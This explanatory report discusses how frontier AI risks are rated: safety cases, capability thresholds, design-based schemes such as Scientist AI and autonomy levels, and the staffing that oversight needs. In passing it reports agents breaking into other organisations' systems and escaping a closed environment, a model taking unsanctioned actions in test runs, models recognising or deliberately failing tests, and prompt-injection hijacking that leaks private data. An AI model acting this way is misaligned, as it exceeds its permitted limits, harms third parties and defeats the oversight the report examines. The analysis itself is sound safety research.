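It is much easier to show that a model can do something, as Astra's rating required, than to show that it cannot, as the CB-2 rating for Opus 5.5 required. One working attack on a browser proves that Astra can break into that browser, even if many other attempts failed. But if a model fails to design a new weapon in 100 attempts, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor instructions, too little computing power or the wrong tasks.

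For this reason, OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. To conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer also has to argue that its tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

A safety case sets out that argument. AISI defines it as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context, and in 2024 it published a template for arguing that a model can't carry out certain cyberattacks. A similar argument about new biological weapons could make these claims:

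1. Anyone who wants to make such a weapon has to complete a certain design task.
2. The model fails an easier version of that task.
3. The testers gave it good tools and enough computing power, and removed its refusals.
4. The model did not fail on purpose.
5. Better tools or further training after its release will not close the gap before the next test.

Each claim needs its own evidence, so a critic can say exactly where the argument is weak. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 in effect challenged the third claim when they objected to the RNA test. OpenAI's experiment with deliberate failure makes the fourth claim hard to support for a model like Astra.

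Separating the claims also shows how quickly doubt accumulates. If the argument needs all five to be true, and they are independent and each 95% certain, the argument is only 77% certain. A developer can strengthen the argument by adding a second line of defence, such as filters that would block the harm even if the model turned out to be capable of it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this approach for the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. It makes eight main claims, including that models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret and that Anthropic has considered the important ways in which harm could occur. The latter is especially hard to prove because Anthropic cannot know whether it has missed any. Anthropic lists as one limitation of the argument that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

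OpenAI has also started to use safety cases. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. As at Boeing, the people who build the product also write the argument for its safety. A safety case gives an outside expert something definite to check only if the company shows them the evidence as well as the conclusions.

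### Ratings since October 2026

Anthropic released the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and again chose CB-1 but not CB-2. This time it used only automated tests for these weapons, because the model was less capable than the company's leading models. This leaves scarce experts free to test the models most likely to cross a threshold.

Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds, and that it recognised tests much more often than earlier Gemini models. He also complains that he often could not tell what the published scores meant, so the report's length is a poor guide to how much outsiders can check.

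On 17 November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, the same ratings it had given GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, a level GPT-6 Astra had not reached eleven weeks earlier. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its other results harder to trust.

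Anthropic judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult biology and chemistry problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which may explain some of the weak results. Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but wants to know what score would have changed it.

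Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic had looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress because of AI. A few days before the new rating, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability. The range is too wide to tell whether the speed-up is above or below a factor of 2. Anthropic could make the next rating easier to check by stating in advance how it will measure the speed-up and how it will treat a result whose range includes the threshold.

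## Rating systems by design: autonomy, generality and access to tools

Capability tests need scarce experts, and their results can be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. Some researchers would rather judge a system by its design. They ask whether it can act on its own, how many subjects it covers and which tools it can use. An official can learn much of this from the specifications before anyone runs a test.

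### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several forms a machine far more intelligent than people could take. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues a broad, open-ended goal and decides for itself what to do. In a city with traffic jams, an oracle would tell officials which junctions cause them, and a genie would retime the traffic lights on request. A sovereign would have standing permission to keep traffic moving by whatever means it judged best.

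Bostrom saw problems with oracles, although they seem easiest to oversee because people carry out every action themselves. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, summarises these problems. An oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or influence the world so that its answers become easier to get right. Even an oracle without these faults could help a criminal. People can easily check some answers, such as the solution to a puzzle, but would have the resources to check only a random sample of others.

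Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a similar design that he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, whereas an agent would also drive the route.

Nobody has built a superintelligent version of any of these. A chatbot without tools is roughly a weak oracle, and a coding agent is roughly a weak genie. The comparison with a genie is imperfect, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026 even though their task was limited.

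### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questions whether advanced AI has to be a single machine with goals. He describes a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a text or testing a program. His slides for a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, explain how this could still lead to very powerful AI. Companies can automate the tasks of research and development one by one. The automated services then help to develop better services, until people can get a new one for almost any task. Progress wouldn't depend on agents, which Drexler calls "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in *Comprehensive AI services*).

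Limited AI services would be easier for people to oversee because each has a defined job and a point at which it stops. A translator can test a translation service without understanding the other services. But somebody would also have to check how the services work together, since a planner, a web browser and a payment service can form a system that spends money.

Some of the limited services Drexler described exist, including systems that only translate or only predict protein shapes. Since 2019, however, companies have increasingly used one general model for translation, programming and many other tasks. A service built on such a model may have abilities that its name doesn't suggest. Drexler called his framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". To test the prescriptive part, researchers would have to give the same work to a set of limited services and to a general agent, then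 compare their faults.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world. Removing any one of them should prevent most of the danger. They propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without goals of its own and could affect the world only by stating probabilities.

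It would have two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and gives simpler theories more weight. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. For a question about harm, the calculation is:

probability of harm = sum over all theories of (probability of the theory × probability of harm if it is true)

Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files, and two theories fit the evidence equally well. If the files are spare copies, deleting them has a 1% chance of causing harm. If they are the only backups, the chance is 60%. The average is 30.5%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would stop the deletion. A model that used only the first theory would have estimated the risk at 1%, and the guardrail would have allowed the deletion.

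Chatbots learn to continue text as a person would, so they can pick up human goals and dishonesty. Scientist AI would treat the sentence "this bridge is safe" as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether the bridge is safe. It would keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer. An election forecast made this way would not have to account for its own effect on voters.

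Bengio and colleagues also expect the preference for simple theories to discourage hidden goals. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would divide it by 1,024. They acknowledge that the danger of hidden goals needs more study, and that researchers have tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields.

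LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is developing the system. In July 2026 it published a mathematical argument for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument is that such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system if certain conditions hold. It will take experiments to find out whether a real neural network would meet those conditions.

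In September Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for more researchers, computing infrastructure and an office in Berlin. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. Until then, outsiders can examine only the theory, not a finished system. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, which will make it hard to build.

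### Aguirre's tiers

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to regulate AI systems according to three properties. Autonomy is how independently a system acts, generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, last revised March 2025) places a system in a higher tier the more of these properties it is strong in.

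A system that is weak in all three properties would face no special requirements. The developer of a system strong in two would have to register it before training and pass independent audits before release. A system strong in all three, which is how the Keep The Future Human website defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), would need a government's approval before training. A further tier covers models whose training exceeds a limit of 10^27 operations, 100 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Aguirre would ban these models until countries agreed to lift the limit.

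The tiers are a legislative proposal, so there is no record yet of how they work in practice. Regulators would first have to define "strong", because an agent that works alone for an hour but not for a week could count as strong or weak in autonomy. Access to tools is also not a separate criterion, so a capable general-purpose agent might get the same rating in a sealed test environment as on the open internet.

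### Levels of agent autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rates agents by how much of a program's operation the model controls. The last column gives invented examples about a shop that receives complaints.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | Everything the program does | Summarises a complaint |
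| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works | Sends the complaint to the right department |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | Which functions to carry out | Fills in a refund form |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how | Which functions exist | Looks up the order, pays the refund and writes to the customer |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code that it writes and runs | Nothing | Writes a program to change how the shop pays refunds |

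Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that nobody should build the most autonomous type of agent. They base this on earlier research and a review of products, not on accident counts for each level. They also find that some benefits grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks.

Agents at the first four levels are in commercial use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of rating schemes, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But today's coding agents routinely write and run new code, which is the table's definition of the highest level. Mitchell and colleagues reserve the term "fully autonomous" for systems that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent's rating depends on whether its constraints hold.

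*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a different scale, based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the model's capability. A company could therefore use one model as a closely supervised assistant in its accounts department and let it work alone on internal notes. An evaluator would need to measure both how well each version performs and how much human involvement it requires.

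### Five systems compared

None of these schemes covers everything an overseer needs to know. A protein-structure predictor and a chatbot are both simple processors on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, although a chatbot can advise on almost anything. An opinion piece on Mondaq suggests also asking whether a person can understand an agent's work in time, and how serious the consequences could be. The following ratings are rough judgements that combine these considerations.

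| System | Autonomy | Generality | Access to tools | Reversibility | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | None | Very low | None | High | Medium |
| Chatbot without tools | Low | High | None | Medium | Medium |
| Coding agent in a closed environment | Medium | Medium | Limited | High | High |
| Swarm with internet access | High | High | Wide | Low | Low |
| Automated AI researcher | Very high | High | Wide | Low | Very low |

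The predictor calculates a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, then stops. Nothing outside the computer changes until a scientist uses the result, so a mistake is easy to discard. Scientists can check the shape in a laboratory, but this may take months.

The chatbot answers questions on almost any subject and then waits for the user. Its developer can correct a wrong answer but can't make the user forget a dangerous one, so the chatbot rates only medium on reversibility. How easy an answer is to check depends on the user, since a doctor can often judge medical advice that a patient has to take on trust.

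The coding agent chooses its own steps, but a person sets the task and decides whether to use the result. The agent can edit files and run tests, and an engineer can restore the old files if something goes wrong. The tests also make its work easier to check. These good ratings hold only while the agent's environment stays closed, and in July OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed environment.

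The swarm can send messages, publish files and enter other people's computers, all actions that nobody can reliably undo. Its agents divide up the work and may start more agents, so one harmful plan can be spread across hundreds of records that each look harmless.

The automated researcher would choose experiments, write the code, train models and interpret the results with little human direction. Deleting a bad experiment might not undo its effects, because later models could already have learned from it. This system's work is the hardest to check, since a wrong conclusion can look right until somebody repeats the experiment.

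### Overseers for each design

The table below applies the staffing formula to invented workloads. It assumes that each employee has 30 productive hours a week and that the agents work around the clock.

| System | Workload | What people check | Employees (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | 1,000 predictions a week | 5% of predictions, 10 minutes each | 0.3 |
| Chatbot without tools | 10 million conversations a day | 1 conversation in 100,000, 10 minutes each | 4 |
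| Coding agents | 100 agents, each finishing two tasks an hour | Every finished task, 5 minutes each | 93 |
| Swarm | The same, with 20 actions an hour per agent | Every finished task, plus 10% of actions for 2 minutes each | 131 |
| Automated AI researchers | 100 systems, each finishing one paper a week | Every paper, 20 hours each | 67 |

These totals can't be used to rank the systems by danger, because the workloads are too different. The chatbot needs only four employees because millions of users do most of the checking, though not always well. The coding agents and the swarm are easier to compare because they finish the same number of tasks. Internet access increases the staff needed by 40%, since somebody has to approve irreversible actions in advance.

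Although the researchers would have only 67 overseers, these would be the hardest to hire because each would have to judge original AI research. Sixty-seven people are more than a tenth of the 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's estimate. At 20 hours per paper, the overseers would also leave most of the record unread. Reading all of it would take about 650 hours in the example that AISI analysed with Transect, and at that rate 100 papers a week would need nearly 2,200 employees. With internet access, the researchers would also need the approvals that the swarm needs.

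### What the 2026 intrusions show about design

The AI systems that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were all agents with tools. This fits the ratings, although the lack of intrusions by chatbots without tools is expected, since they have no means of entering a computer. The pattern also doesn't show how dangerous agents with tools are per run, because the companies haven't published the number of harmless runs. If there were 200 serious intrusions in a million runs with internet access, the rate would be one in 5,000, but in 100 million runs it would be one in 500,000, and a company could justify far fewer reviewers.

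AISI's test in July does have a known number of runs, and it suggests that design is only part of the explanation. All seven models had internet access and the same kind of task, but Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs and five other models took none. Those five had only 44 runs between them, so their true rate could be as high as about 7%, even if the runs were independent. Still, the difference is large enough that a regulator who looked only at design would have missed Mythos 5's higher rate of unsanctioned actions.

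### Harm without autonomy or tools

A system that can't act can still tell a person how to do harm. GPT-6 Astra's High rating for biology came from tests of knowledge and problem-solving, and removing its internet access would not remove that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse Scientist AI to design weapons or propaganda. They suggest having a second copy of the system check each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the probability of harm is too high.

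Narrow systems can be dangerous too. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported changing a program for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of them, and producing a usable weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. A design tool for biology could be misused in a similar way. It would have little autonomy, generality or access to tools, so a rating based on those three alone would put it among the safest systems.

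Watching such a program run would help little, because designing a medicine can look much the same as designing a poison. The useful overseers would be the people who decide who gets access and those who check orders at companies that make chemicals or DNA.

### Gwern's objection

Gwern argues that even if people start with systems that only answer questions, they will turn them into agents. One reason is speed. When a person has to approve each step, faster AI helps only up to a limit:

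maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the original time spent on human review

If human review takes half of a process's time, even infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process. A share trader who removes the reviewer can beat a competitor who keeps one. The reviewer may also eventually make results worse. In chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, the people at first improved the computer's play, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

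Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than systems that only answer questions, because agents can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think. An agent can always decide not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a system that can't act. This comparison covers only performance on the task and leaves out accidents and the people needed to prevent them.

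*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best way to reach a goal, the plan it returns may involve using the tool itself, since it is one of the most useful resources its owner has.

Events have largely supported Gwern's argument. AI companies first sold chatbots and now sell agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to demand from users. OpenAI stopped its most capable models from using tools in September 2026, but only for 11 days. The two designs may still specialise, though. A company could use a question-answering model for most of the difficult thinking and a simpler agent for the few steps that require action.

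Bengio and colleagues agree that competition favours agents, and don't expect a better design to win by itself. They say countries have to coordinate, and that regulation would be easier to agree on if a safer system could provide many of the same benefits. Their main example is science, where Scientist AI could suggest the experiment most likely to distinguish between rival theories, people would carry it out, and the results would improve the next suggestion. This is a good answer for research in which the laboratory work takes months anyway, but a poor one for share trading, where companies want to eliminate the delay a human causes. For agents that companies build regardless, they propose the guardrail.

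Aguirre's answer is to change what is profitable. Besides the tiers and the limit on computation, he wants developers of systems with all three properties to be liable for any harm the systems cause, even if the developers took care. The chapter *Engineering the future* argues that society can still build and benefit from many other forms of AI. He admits that companies are heading in the opposite direction, so his reply depends on governments passing and enforcing these laws. A company in a country without such laws would keep the advantage that Gwern describes.

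### Safe designs connected to tools

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code. Someone could write a program that works like this:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal.
3. Carry out the most promising action.
4. Add the result to the next question and start again.

Even if the predictor answers every question honestly and remembers nothing afterwards, a program around it can supply a goal, memory and tools, and the two together form an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion themselves and say that technical measures alone can't prevent it.

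LawZero plans to leave searching and other tool use to separate code that people can inspect, with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. This could work while LawZero or a trusted customer runs the system, but users who write their own code can leave the guardrail out. A developer can still look for suspicious series of questions and cut off the user if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights.

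A rating should therefore cover the whole system, and its operator should repeat it whenever someone adds a tool. In the earlier example, four employees were enough for a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day. Suppose the company lets the chatbot send one email in 1% of those conversations, and staff check one in every 100 emails, spending two minutes on each. The company then needs about eight more employees, which triples the staff to about 12, even though the model hasn't changed.

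Read-only access is safer than permission to send, but it still carries a risk. Mitchell and colleagues describe hijacking, in which an outsider's instructions lead an agent to reveal confidential information. An assistant that reads a customer's private files and opens web pages could encounter such instructions on a page and then send out private information in the address of the next page it requests.
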